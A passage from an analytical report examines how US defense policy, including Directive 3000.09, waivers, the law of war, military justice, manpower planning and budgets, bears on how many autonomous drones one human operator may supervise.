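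The counter-argument is convincing if the approval papers specify 1:4, or if the service relied on that ratio to show that operators could intervene in time. It is weak if the papers never mention crew size, because the officials then approved the weapon without limiting how many people operate it. Another reason to doubt it is that all five listed items describe the weapon or its task, and the drafters could easily have added the crew if they had wanted to include it.

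Even if the argument is right, the unit has no reason to consult the flow chart, which begins when someone proposes a weapon for formal development or fielding. The unit has had its drones for years and is proposing neither. Combatant commanders have a separate duty to use weapons consistently with their approval, but the review process doesn't assign anyone to check whether a new ratio is still within that approval.

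The best safeguard is probably the monitoring that the officials must verify before fielding. The 2023 checklist calls for a regime that will "identify and address" changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. A higher ratio of drones to operators is a change in use, so a well-designed regime would record how many drones each operator supervises and flag any sharp increase. But the service could "address" the increase without a new review, through extra training, a new display or a memo that accepts the risk.

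| Drones | Result of moving from 1:4 to 1:20 |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no intended autonomous mode | No senior review at either ratio |
| Operator-supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles against materiel | No senior review if operators can still stop an attack in time |
| Operator-supervised, hunting vehicles, approved at 1:4 | No clear duty to seek a new review, but a good argument for one if the approval relied on 1:4 |
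| Operator-supervised, hunting vehicles, designed for 1:20 and not yet approved | Senior review at both stages |

A service that wanted one person to supervise five times as many drones would often install better software first. If the new algorithms differed enough from the old ones to fall outside the approval, the drones would need another review, and the officials could examine the crew plan then. A service that gave each operator more drones without improving the software would be less likely to face another review, even though its operators would have less help from the software.

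### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Both editions of the directive allow this waiver, but the department changed its terms in 2023.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request it | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for policy, acquisition and sustainment, or research and engineering, or the vice chairman |
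| Reason | Urgent military operational need | Urgent military need |
| Legal review | The waiver could not remove it | No exception in the waiver clause |

The 2012 text most naturally reads as requiring all three officials to request a waiver together. The current text uses "or", so one official can request a waiver despite the others' doubts. An under secretary who thought a crew plan reckless could block an ordinary approval but could not stop a colleague from asking the deputy secretary for a waiver.

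The 2023 version has no exception for legal review, but a waiver still does not remove the review itself. The waiver covers only the requirements in Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, so it can remove the senior officials' duty to verify that the legal review is complete. Paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the services to ensure that lawyers review any weapon they intend to acquire or modify, and other department directives also require such reviews. The 2012 wording made this limit on the waiver plain, while a reader of the 2023 version has to compare two sections to find it.

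For the same reason, a waiver does not change the standard of human judgment in paragraph 1.2.a or the testing rules in Section 3. The weapon must still allow appropriate judgment, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that it does. The directive does not require the service to compensate with more operators, a lower ratio or a later review, and it sets no time limit on the waiver. An urgent need is likely to arise when many units are fighting and trained operators are scarce, so the check on crew plans may be waived when those plans are hardest to carry out.

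The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025), enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It does not have to mention the crew. Lawmakers could ask about the crew after receiving the notice, but units might have used the weapon for weeks by then.

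### What the public knows about the reviews

In 2019, almost seven years after the directive first took effect, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. The outlet suggested that either no weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had waived the review for any that did. The first explanation is plausible because the exemptions covered existing missile defenses and every semi-autonomous weapon that met the communications rule then in force. Many of the most advanced autonomous programs were also still experiments in 2023.

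The department has said less since then. In January 2023, when groups that campaign against autonomous weapons asked about past reviews, it told them it could not comment on specific weapons. That November, a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, according to Bajak's *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023). The question had practical importance because Replicator was a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) called officials "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through review and with what result. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

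The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or had already done so. As of July, Just Security had found no reports that the military had authorized an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct statement that it had not. It said Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

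Secrecy has a military justification, because it keeps enemies from learning which weapons can attack without a link to their operators and so cannot be stopped by jamming. But it also keeps anyone outside the department from knowing how the reviewers treat crew plans, since no published decision shows them accepting, limiting or rejecting a ratio.

Congress has sought a fuller record. In *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, it required the secretary to report to the defense committees by 31 December 2025 and every year until the end of 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials approved, those that received waivers, those under review and those not approved. A year later, in *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, Congress extended parts of the report to cover legal reviews. The reports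 must be unclassified, but the department may put details in a classified annex.

The first report does not appear to be public. Even a complete copy might reveal little about staffing, because the law requires lists of weapons and some dates but not crew ratios or conditions of approval. The required lists also have no category for exempt weapons, so they could omit a semi-autonomous drone with one operator for every twenty aircraft. The second report is due on 31 December 2026.

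## What the directive asks of commanders in the field

Two paragraphs of the directive govern how a unit uses its drones after they have been designed, tested and reviewed, for example when it moves from four drones per operator to twenty. Paragraph 1.2.b requires "appropriate care" from everyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Paragraph 2.12.a requires combatant commanders, who run operations, to use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. Neither paragraph mentions crew size, but the best argument that the directive limits it indirectly rests on 2.12.a.

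### Appropriate care

The directive doesn't define "appropriate care", but it makes individuals responsible for taking it. An operator who receives twenty drones still has to take care over each strike he approves, if necessary by letting targets wait. The commander who assigned him the drones has the same duty. In practice, it is easier to show that an operator approved a strike without looking than to show that a staffing decision made hours earlier was careless.

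Paragraph 1.2.b also requires people to follow the law of war, treaties, rules of engagement and "weapon system safety rules". The Department of Defense defines safety rules as guidance from a competent authority on weapon safety issues that present a significant risk of mishap, including unintended death. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons comes from a manual that gives this kind of guidance. If a service wrote a minimum crew into the safety rules for an armed drone, paragraph 1.2.b would require everyone who used the drone to follow it. The directive would then support a staffing minimum set by the service.

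Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how forces may attack, could have a similar effect without mentioning crew size. For example, they might require an operator to watch each target for two minutes before approving a strike. If each of twenty drones needed a decision every ten minutes, the unit would have 120 decisions to make an hour, which would take 240 minutes of watching. That would require at least four operators, so a plan to use one would fail.

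### The argument from the tested crew

Paragraph 2.12.a lists seven things with which a commander's use of a weapon must be consistent: its design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine, TTPs (the written methods by which units use it) and approval. The argument for an indirect limit on crew ratios runs as follows:

1. Testers tried the drones, and officials approved them, with one operator for every four.
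2. That ratio is part of the testing and approval with which commanders must be consistent.
3. Using one operator for every twenty drones is not consistent with it.
4. Therefore commanders may not raise the ratio to 1:20.

The starting point will be false for some weapons. Semi-autonomous drones don't need senior approval, and nobody has to record the ratio used in their trials. Even if testers did use 1:4, the ratio may be only a circumstance of the trial, like the weather and terrain, and commanders don't have to reproduce all of those. The ratio becomes a condition of use if someone writes it down as a limit, which they can do in several places.

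| Item in paragraph 2.12.a | What it might contain about the crew | Likely effect on a move to 1:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | How many drones one control station can command | Prevents it if the station handles only four |
| Testing | The ratio used in trials | Evidence against it, but a clear bar only if testers stated a limit |
| Certification and training | The ratio at which operators practiced | A reason to retrain them first |
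| Doctrine | Usually principles, though it could fix a ratio | Depends on the wording, with room for exceptions |
| TTPs | A fixed ratio, a range, or nothing | Prevents it if they fix 1:4, until someone rewrites them |
| Approval | The weapon's category, and perhaps conditions | Prevents it if the officials made 1:4 a condition |

Doctrine constrains commanders less than it seems to, because American joint publications normally require commanders to follow them unless the commander judges that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs develops joint doctrine and tactics, techniques, and procedures (TTPs) for these weapons and could set a common staffing ratio for all the services, but the directive doesn't require one. The services could also fix the ratio in their own TTPs or leave it to the unit.

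The wording on approval is also too narrow to support the argument. Commanders must act consistently with the approval of weapons "as autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems". This most naturally means that they may not use a weapon approved as semi-autonomous as if it were autonomous. It is less clear that they must preserve every assumption in the approval papers.

If the trials used 1:4 and nobody wrote down a limit, the lack of a limit does not make 1:20 consistent with the trials. A commander who used 1:20 would break no written limit, but the trials would give no reason to think that ratio would work.

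American statements about the purpose of the rule support the stricter reading. In its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, the United States concluded from the Patriot shootdowns that better training and adherence to established tactics could prevent unintended engagements. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), another paper for the UN talks, calls for doctrine, training and procedures to keep the use of weapons consistent with their design, testing and review. It warns of "unanticipated problems" if forces use a weapon in ways its developers and testers did not contemplate. But its example involves a change in what the weapon does: forces take a weapon built to strike a target its operator has chosen and use it to find targets nobody knew about. A higher ratio changes only how closely someone watches the weapon.

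A strict reading also needs a limit, because war always differs from a trial, and a commander who had to match all the trial conditions could hardly use the weapon. A sensible test is whether the evidence for the weapon's safety depended on the condition that has changed. If trials showed that operators with four supervised autonomous drones each stopped nearly every mistaken attack, that evidence depended on the ratio and no longer supports a commander who moves to twenty drones per operator. If the drones are semi-autonomous and wait for the operator's answer, the commander has a better case that the trials still apply.

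The argument is therefore sound when TTPs, safety rules or an approval fix the ratio, and good when the safety evidence relied on that ratio. It fails when the documents let the unit choose the ratio and the trials provide little evidence about the operator. Even a written ratio can be changed by revising the document that contains it. A service could remove the obstacle in its TTPs by rewriting them for 1:20, although the commander would still have to explain how the new tactics are consistent with a trial at 1:4.

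Paragraph 2.12.c is firmer but covers less. Combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions from senior review, unless the senior officials specifically approve. It would require a commander to stop an overloaded crew from switching semi-autonomous drones into an unapproved autonomous mode, but not from hurriedly approving targets one by one.

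### What the law of war adds

The department's Law of War Manual, its main guide to the law of war, was first issued in June 2015. Its passage on autonomous weapons treats the rules on attacks as duties of people rather than of weapons. The United States took the same position at the UN talks in 2017, saying that a weapon need not determine whether its target is lawful, but that people must use the weapon in a discriminate and proportionate manner.

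The manual sets out three rules on attacks, which the United States quoted in its 2019 paper. Combatants may direct attacks only against military objectives. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to civilians. None of these rules specifies a number of operators, but crew size can affect whether an attack complies with them.

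A hypothetical example shows how it affects the rule on excessive harm. A commander sends twenty supervised autonomous drones to attack twenty vehicles near a town, and the software picks a civilian vehicle once in 50 attacks. Each mistake would kill five people unless an operator stopped the attack.

| | Five operators (1:4) | One operator (1:20) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong choices by the software | 0.4 | 0.4 |
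| Share that operators stop | 80% | 30% |
| Expected civilian deaths | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The plan with one operator more than triples the expected deaths. That may still be lawful if the vehicles are launchers about to fire on a city, but may be unlawful if they are empty trucks. The law sets no general ratio of operators to drones but can forbid a given ratio in a particular attack. To apply the rule properly, the commander needs to know roughly how many mistakes one operator would miss with twenty drones.

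The rule on precautions, by contrast, depends on what the unit can do. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Monitoring a weapon in operation may be a feasible precaution, and the United States noted in its 2019 paper that the decision on feasibility might fall to a commander with the authority to direct the necessary resources. If four trained operators are idle, that commander would struggle to explain why they could not help watch the drones. Assigning a second person to watch is not feasible if the unit has only one operator left. A force that trains too few operators therefore has to supervise less under this rule, though it is still barred from launching an attack that would cause excessive harm.

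The law also affects how an operator may rely on software that recommends targets. In its 2020 commentaries for the UN talks, the United States gave three factors: how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the operator weighs the machine's assessment appropriately against other information, and how urgent the decision is. An operator rushing through requests from twenty drones has little time to consult other information. The commentaries' examples of urgency are combat and an imminent attack, and a queue that the unit created by cutting its crew is a weaker reason to hurry than either.

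A 2023 revision of the manual strengthened this point. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the new text describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives, and it includes a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. An operator who has not had time to look should therefore hold fire. But according to the same announcement, personnel may act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have, which leaves room for quick decisions in a large battle.

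Critics have long thought the manual too lenient with commanders. Just Security's *DOD's Unbalanced Stance on Precautions Against Harming Civilians* objected that the original edition seemed to excuse a commander from a precaution if it carried any risk of military disadvantage. Under that standard, a commander could decline to assign extra operators because they were needed elsewhere. A later Just Security article welcomed the next major revision's much longer section on precautions, which covered both what the law requires and the further precautions the US military often takes.

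Lawyers also disagree about how much existing law restricts autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future weapons, and that the relevant question is when commanders must take greater care. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), arguing that existing law already imposes "strict constraints" on these weapons and prohibits some of them altogether. It also calls for clearly stated conditions and limits on their use. These could include a limit on crew ratios, but commanders can't derive a figure for it from the general rules.

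### What follows a breach

The directive contains no penalties. A combatant commander who ignored it would answer to the secretary of defense, who could order a change or relieve the commander. Lower-ranking officers answer to their own superiors. For criminal punishment, the most relevant provision is Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law that applies to service members. It covers three kinds of conduct:

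- violating a lawful general order or regulation
- disobeying another lawful order that the person knew about and had a duty to obey
- dereliction of duty

A charge of violating the directive itself would probably fail. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, regulations that supply only general guidelines may not be enforceable as general orders, and "appropriate care" is a very general guideline. When the department wants a regulation to be enforceable in this way, it can say so explicitly, as it has for parts of its ethics rules.

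A specific order is much easier to enforce. If a general orders that no operator may supervise more than four drones, a squadron commander who knows of the order and assigns twenty has disobeyed it. But Article 92, under which the commander could be charged, can also be used against an operator who refuses the extra drones because he thinks twenty is too many. Military law generally presumes that orders are lawful, so the operator refuses at his own risk, and the case against him may be stronger than the case against his commander.

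Dereliction covers neglect as well as deliberate failure, so it could reach a commander who knew that operators were missing mistakes and did nothing. It does not cover someone who makes an honest effort but fails through ineptitude, which would protect many overloaded operators. The prosecution would also have to prove what the commander's duty was. In its 2020 commentaries, the United States noted that doctrine and procedures provide standards for holding commanders and operators accountable, but a court has no such standard for staffing if the doctrine sets no staffing ratio.

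Prosecutors also have to distinguish a bad result from a violation. The United States said in 2017 that accidents and malfunctions do not violate the law of war even when they kill civilians, and that decision-makers must be judged on the information available to them at the time. This protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it gives them little incentive to find out how operators perform with twenty drones.

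The US military's response to its October 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how it may treat serious mistakes. The crew of a US gunship mistook the hospital for a building that the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. US Central Command's investigation found that some personnel had breached the rules of engagement and the law of war, but it did not find that they had attacked a hospital intentionally. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced a court-martial. The case did not involve autonomous weapons, and the gunship had a large crew.

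Service members may report violations of regulations or dangers to safety to an inspector general before anyone dies, and federal law forbids superiors to retaliate against them for it. An inspector general can investigate a ratio of 1:20 and recommend a lower one but cannot order it. The secretary of defense may also stop the department's inspector general from investigating matters that involve sensitive operational plans, if that is necessary for national security.

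Investigators need to know how many drones each operator was controlling when something went wrong. The United States suggested in 2019 that weapons could automatically log their operation and flag unusual uses for review. The same logs could record the number of drones per operator, but the directive does not require that.

People outside the military have no evident way to enforce the directive in court. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency that ignores its own rules, excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war. The law that lets people seek compensation from the government for negligence excludes claims arising from wartime combat or in foreign countries. American troops generally cannot sue over service-related injuries either, including those caused by their own side's drones. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous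 weapons, concludes in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* that someone wrongly targeted has "no real legal recourse". The military sometimes makes voluntary payments to victims' families, but without ruling on whether the crew was too small.

### The case for leaving crew size to commanders

Commanders have good reasons to want discretion over staffing. Suppose five operators are supervising twenty drones, four each, to protect a convoy. A rocket hits the control post and kills three of the operators. Under a strict limit of four drones per operator, the two survivors would have to withdraw twelve drones, perhaps while the convoy was under attack. If they instead took ten each, the queue model predicts that 12% of requests would wait more than half a minute, up from 4% before the strike. Many commanders would accept that delay to save the convoy, and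 many people would agree with them.

A surge of enemy drones can create the same problem without any casualties, because the work grows faster than help can arrive. A lost link can also create it. If one control station loses contact with its drones and another can still reach them, it may be safer for the second operator to take them than to leave them with nobody. The commander on the spot also knows things that someone writing rules in Washington can't, such as whether the drones are over open sea or a crowded market. A commander with discretion can also assign fewer drones than the tactics allow.

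This argument justifies exceptions to a limit better than it justifies having no limit. The nuclear two-person rule and the civil rule of one drone per pilot both allow departures in an emergency but apply the rest of the time. The unit in the test case plans to work at 1:20 every day, rather than to make up for operators who have been killed.

Hunt and colleagues' findings about sudden jumps in numbers suggest that an operator who takes over a dead colleague's drones in an emergency may be least able to supervise them just when the commander most wants to keep them flying. The commander often has other options, such as ordering some drones to hold fire, narrowing the area they search or using them only to observe.

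One middle course would give commanders more guidance but let them decide how many weapons each operator controls. CNAS (2021) proposed seven principles for using autonomous functions in armed conflict, intended to complement the directive and preserve human judgment. Another middle course would set a normal ratio of weapons to operators for each weapon and let commanders exceed it in an emergency if they reported it afterwards, as the nuclear safety rules already require. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a report when a commander gives an operator more drones than anyone has tested, so a ratio adopted in an emergency could become the unit's normal practice unnoticed.

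## Where crew numbers are decided: manpower plans and budgets

A commander can limit each operator to four drones only if the unit has enough operators, and other people usually settle that years before the drones arrive. They do so in five stages. A requirements document states what the weapon must do. In human systems integration, planners plan the operator's job along with the machine. A manpower estimate counts the people the weapon will need, a manning document lists the posts in each unit, and the yearly budget either pays for those posts or leaves them empty.

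| Stage | Who decides | Workload analysis | Binding effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements document | The service, with less joint review than before | Only if the service makes workload a requirement | Binds developers until the service changes it | New joint process since January |
| Human systems integration | The program manager | Part of the design work, with no fixed limit | None by itself | Instruction 5000.95 probably still in force |
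| Manpower estimate | The service's manpower office | A headcount, which need not test workload | None by itself | No separate estimate required by law since 2015 |
| Manning document | Service headquarters | Varies with the service and type of unit | Fixes the posts but leaves their daily use to commanders | Still in use |
| Yearly budget | Congress and the president | None | Limits money and total personnel | Renewed every year |

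### Crew size in the requirements

A requirements document can raise or lower the number of drones per operator. If the Army requires that one operator be able to control at least twenty drones, the engineers must reach twenty and have no reason to stop there. If it requires that operators stop 95% of mistaken attacks in time, the engineers have to find out how many drones one operator can handle.

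When a crew number appears in a requirement, it may well be a maximum. The US Navy's early requirements for the littoral combat ship, a small and highly automated warship, accepted a core crew of up to 50 and set a goal of 15. The Navy settled on 40, then added ten people for the first ship's deployment to Singapore in 2013. GAO reported in 2014 that the sailors still averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight. The ship had little room for more people, so an optimistic crew estimate was hard to correct once the ship was built. A service could create the same problem in a drone control room if it bought one console for every twenty drones.

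Until January 2026, the services wrote requirements under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A council of senior officers, led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the most important documents. JCIDS gave most weight to a few "key performance parameters", and a weapon that missed one could lose its approval. An overview by the Department of Defense (2023) connects human systems integration with two of them, force protection and survivability, which concern whether the crew survives an attack. Other human considerations came under a lower category, "Other System Attributes". A service could include operator workload in a requirement, but JCIDS did not oblige it to treat workload as critical.

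In August 2025, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* directed the Joint Requirements Oversight Council to stop validating most of the services' own requirements and concentrate on ranking problems that affect the whole force. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) on 15 January 2026.

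JCIDS never limited crew ratios, so the reform removed no such limit. But it did reduce the role of an outside panel that could have questioned an unrealistic crew plan. The service that will have to pay for the operators now decides more of the requirement by itself.

### Planning the operator's job

Human systems integration covers crew size, training, the design of controls, personnel skills, safety, living conditions and protection from attack. Directive 3000.09's interface clause does not require a workload calculation, but analysts can carry one out. If the operator's tasks don't fit into the time available, the program can simplify the display, automate a task, train operators differently or add people.

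DoD Instruction 5000.95, dated 1 April 2022, contains the department's rules on the subject. An older acquisition instruction told program managers to minimize or eliminate features that demand excessive mental effort or create workload-intensive tasks, and 5000.95 very probably keeps that aim. Engineers need to do some workload analysis to pursue it. But a duty to minimize workload is weaker than a limit on workload. A system with one operator for every twenty drones might meet that duty if the engineers had made each drone as easy to supervise as they reasonably could.

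Congress also requires the secretary, acting through the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, to coordinate and manage human systems integration throughout the department's acquisition programs. Slides by DeLuca, which the department cleared for release in 2023, quote the statute. This duty secures high-level attention to the subject, but it doesn't set a maximum number of drones.

The program manager must ensure the work is done, and also answers for the program's cost and schedule. The findings bind a developer only when someone writes them into a requirement, a contract or test criteria. If analysts conclude that one operator can supervise eight drones, the manager can still continue with a plan for twenty per operator unless one of those documents includes the limit.

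Instruction 5000.95 seems to have remained in force through the first months of the 2026 reforms. Washington Headquarters Services, which publishes the department's orders, listed no change to it or to Directive 3000.09 between 16 January and 7 May 2026, although the department amended its main acquisition instruction, 5000.02, on 8 April. The list is weak evidence, because cancelled documents appear on a separate page that only people with a department identity card can open. But the Department of War still offered a human systems integration guidebook on its website in May, which makes it unlikely that the instruction had been cancelled by then.

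Directive 3000.09 does not cite Instruction 5000.95, and the instruction, which covers trucks and radios as well as weapons, probably does not cite the directive. The two are linked only through the general acquisition system. The department's top acquisition directive, 5000.01, calls for human systems integration, and Directive 3000.09 refers to acquisition documents. But nobody has to show the senior reviewers of an autonomous weapon the workload analysis that its engineers prepared.

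### From a headcount to a cost

Federal law used to require a manpower estimate for major weapons programs. Under the version published in GPO's *Independent cost estimates; operational manpower requirements* (2011), the secretary of defense could not approve the development or production of a major program without considering an estimate of the total personnel needed to operate, maintain and support the weapon.

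AcqNotes' *Manpower estimates*, an entry on a private reference site, describes how the department produced the estimate. The program manager prepared it, and the service's manpower authority, normally the assistant secretary for manpower and reserve affairs, approved it. The final version went to the under secretary for personnel and readiness. The under secretary's office has no seat on the working group for autonomous weapons, so the estimate gave it a regular chance to see how many people a weapon would need.

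Congress repealed the requirement for a separate manpower estimate in section 831 of the defense act for fiscal year 2016, which became law in November 2015. Wifcon's *Repeal of requirement for stand-alone manpower estimates for major defense acquisition programs* reproduces the reasons. The Senate Armed Services Committee called the separate requirement "unnecessary and duplicative", because an estimate of a program's full cost would also cover personnel. The House Armed Services Committee noted that the manpower estimate was meant to identify personnel and training needs early enough for officials to act, and suggested that another law, on managing the department's whole workforce, might help serve that purpose.

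The replacement is now section 3222 of title 10 of the US Code. According to the text on GovInfo, an independent estimate must include the cost of "trained manpower to operate, maintain, and support the program" once it is fully deployed. The director of cost assessment and program evaluation, who works outside the services, must conduct or approve the estimate, and the official who decides whether the program may proceed must then consider it. Counsel Stack's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, which includes laws passed after the defense act of December 2025, still contained the requirement.

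Congress has also narrowed when the requirement applies. The 2021 text published by Justia required an additional estimate before a program began to mature its technology, with an analysis of the factors most likely to change the program's cost, which would often have included crew size. The current section applies only from engineering development, by which time a service may already have chosen its control stations and concept of employment.

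An independent cost estimate can still expose an unrealistic crew size. If a service assumes 240 operators for a job that will take 1,200, it understates the cost, and an outside analyst has good reason to object. The estimate is probably the best statutory check on crew numbers, even though its purpose is financial. But the official only has to consider it, and an accurate price for 240 people doesn't show that they can do the work.

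Many drone programs would not be subject to even this check. The requirement applies to major programs, for which Congress has set cost thresholds of hundreds of millions of dollars for development and billions for production. A thousand drones at $100,000 each would cost $100 million. Programs on the fast-track middle tier of acquisition have also fallen outside the legal definition of a major program.

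### Posts on paper

A manning document turns the plan into jobs. The Army uses tables that list the soldiers and equipment in each type of unit, the Navy has separate documents for ships and squadrons, and the Air Force has a document for each unit. Service headquarters approve these documents. The services use different methods to set the number of jobs, and analysts can count hours of truck repair more easily than they can measure how well an operator judges targets. A service that buys a new drone could base the number on measured workload, the crew of an older drone, or how many people it can spare.

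The Air Force plans its drone squadrons with a "crew ratio", which here means the number of crews available for each continuous patrol. In *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014), GAO found that the Air Force had operated below its preferred ratio and had never set a minimum. GAO recommended that it set a minimum ratio, below which a unit could not operate without unacceptable risk to its mission and to safety.

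Such a rule would set a true minimum staffing level, but it would protect operators mainly from fatigue and lost training. A crew normally flew one aircraft at a time, so the Air Force could have met any minimum number of crews per patrol without deciding how many aircraft one crew might control. If the Air Force later gave each crew four aircraft, it would have to redefine the ratio, or it could appear to have four times as many crews as before.

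A post that exists on paper may be empty. In February 2024, the Army announced that it would cut about 24,000 posts, most of them already empty, because it had more posts than soldiers to fill them. A drone unit could likewise have far fewer operators at its consoles than the 1,200 listed in its manning document, which would still show a ratio of 1:4.

Each year Congress authorizes the number of active-duty troops for each service and appropriates money to pay them. The services then divide these troops among their units, so a new drone unit competes for people with ships, infantry and hospitals. The Joint Staff's resources office, which also advises the reviewers of autonomous weapons, may see a shortage of operators, but it cannot create more of them. Assigning more drones to each operator is an easy way to stay within the allotted numbers without admitting that the unit has too few people.

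### What the ratio does to the budget

Suppose a service wants to keep 1,000 drones supervised around the clock. With one operator for every four drones, it must fill 250 seats at all times. With one for every 20, it must fill 50. A week has 168 hours, so if each operator works 35 hours a week at the console, each seat takes 168 ÷ 35 = 4.8 people. The first plan therefore needs 1,200 operators and the second needs 240.

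The table starts with the plan for a 1:4 ratio and shows what happens when some posts are empty. The unit can keep the 35-hour week and give each operator more drones, or keep the ratio and make everyone work longer.

| Operators in post | Seats filled at 35 hours a week | Drones per operator | Weekly hours needed to keep 1:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 250 | 4 | 35 |
| 960 | 200 | 5 | 44 |
| 600 | 125 | 8 | 70 |
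| 240 | 50 | 20 | 175 |

A unit with 80% of its operators can cope by lengthening their hours or by giving each of them more drones. At half strength, it must choose between 70-hour weeks and twice as many drones per operator. With 240 operators, a 1:4 ratio is impossible because each operator would have to work more than 168 hours a week. Duty-hour limits and crew ratios therefore depend on each other. If a service enforces strict rest rules but doesn't limit drones per operator, a shortage of operators will leave each one with more drones.

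Staffing also has to cover the busiest night, not only the average one. If the service normally flies 100 drones at a time, 120 operators are enough to keep one operator for every four drones around the clock. If a commander then launches all 1,000 drones at once and calls every operator to a console, each operator has about eight drones, and nobody is left for the next shift. A manning document that is sound for the planned pace of operations can still leave a unit badly short of operators in the first week of a war.

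To estimate the cost of the choice, we assume an operator costs $120,000 a year in pay, benefits and training. This round figure is invented, and real costs vary with rank and specialty.

| | 1:4 | 1:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1,200 | 240 |
| Cost per year | $144 million | $28.8 million |
| Cost over ten years | $1.44 billion | $288 million |

The extra 960 operators would cost the service $115.2 million every year, which is more than the one-time price of the whole fleet if the drones cost $100,000 each. The saving applies only to operators. The number of mechanics, launch crews and communications staff depends mostly on how many drones the unit flies, so having one person at the console for every twenty drones doesn't make the unit one-fifth the size.

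As drones get cheaper, their operators make up a larger share of the total cost. A full crew adds little to the cost of a $20 million aircraft, but when drones are bought by the thousand, most of the possible savings are in people. The pressure to assign more drones to each operator is therefore likely to be strongest for the weapons that the department wants in the largest numbers.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

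On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters for autonomous and robotic systems. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the department planned to establish it by 1 October 2027 and to ask Congress for the necessary legislation. Hegseth also said each military department was phasing in new job specialties, with "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters".

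A memo of 30 November gave the team setting up the command its next deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to direct the services on "career fields and ratings for robotics" (ratings are the Navy's enlisted occupations) by 4 December, discuss the command's powers over acquisition with Congress by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The reported terms of the memo don't include a number of drones per operator.

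A career field could still improve supervision. It lets a service recruit, train and promote people for the work, so operators may become more skilled and leave less often. The service can also spot a shortage by comparing the operators it has with the posts it wants to fill. But the career field determines what operators learn, and manning documents and budgets still set the number in each unit.

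Ten warrant officers completed the Army's first Robotics Technician Integrator course at Fort Bragg on 2 October (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026) describes robotics technicians as experts who will advise commanders on how to deploy autonomous systems. Such an adviser may be the person in a unit best able to explain why a 1:20 ratio won't work. But the commander can overrule the advice, and the adviser does not replace the four missing operators.

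The services are also reorganizing around these weapons. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that a memo of 1 October ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth said every service would set up a component of the new joint command. These headquarters could agree on common crew standards, which would be easier than persuading each service's drone units separately. But they could also agree on a high ratio and spread it to the whole force.

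The memo describes the joint command's mission as building "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy weapons that cost more than the weapons used against them. Neither phrase rules out large crews, but a commander with these aims will find it harder to justify 1,200 operators than 240 without evidence that the extra people prevent losses or mistaken attacks.

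The command's planned powers also point to a gap in the 2023 directive. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and its organizers are seeking powers over acquisition. If it developed drones on its own, the directive's general policy would cover it, but paragraph 2.9.a would not name it among those responsible for designing weapons to allow appropriate human judgment.

American officials have sometimes set targets for one person to control many vehicles. In its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan* (2009), the Air Force envisioned one pilot controlling up to four aircraft, partly to reduce staffing. DARPA's OFFSET program later pursued swarms of up to 250 vehicles for small infantry units. These were technology goals for how many vehicles planners hoped people could control.

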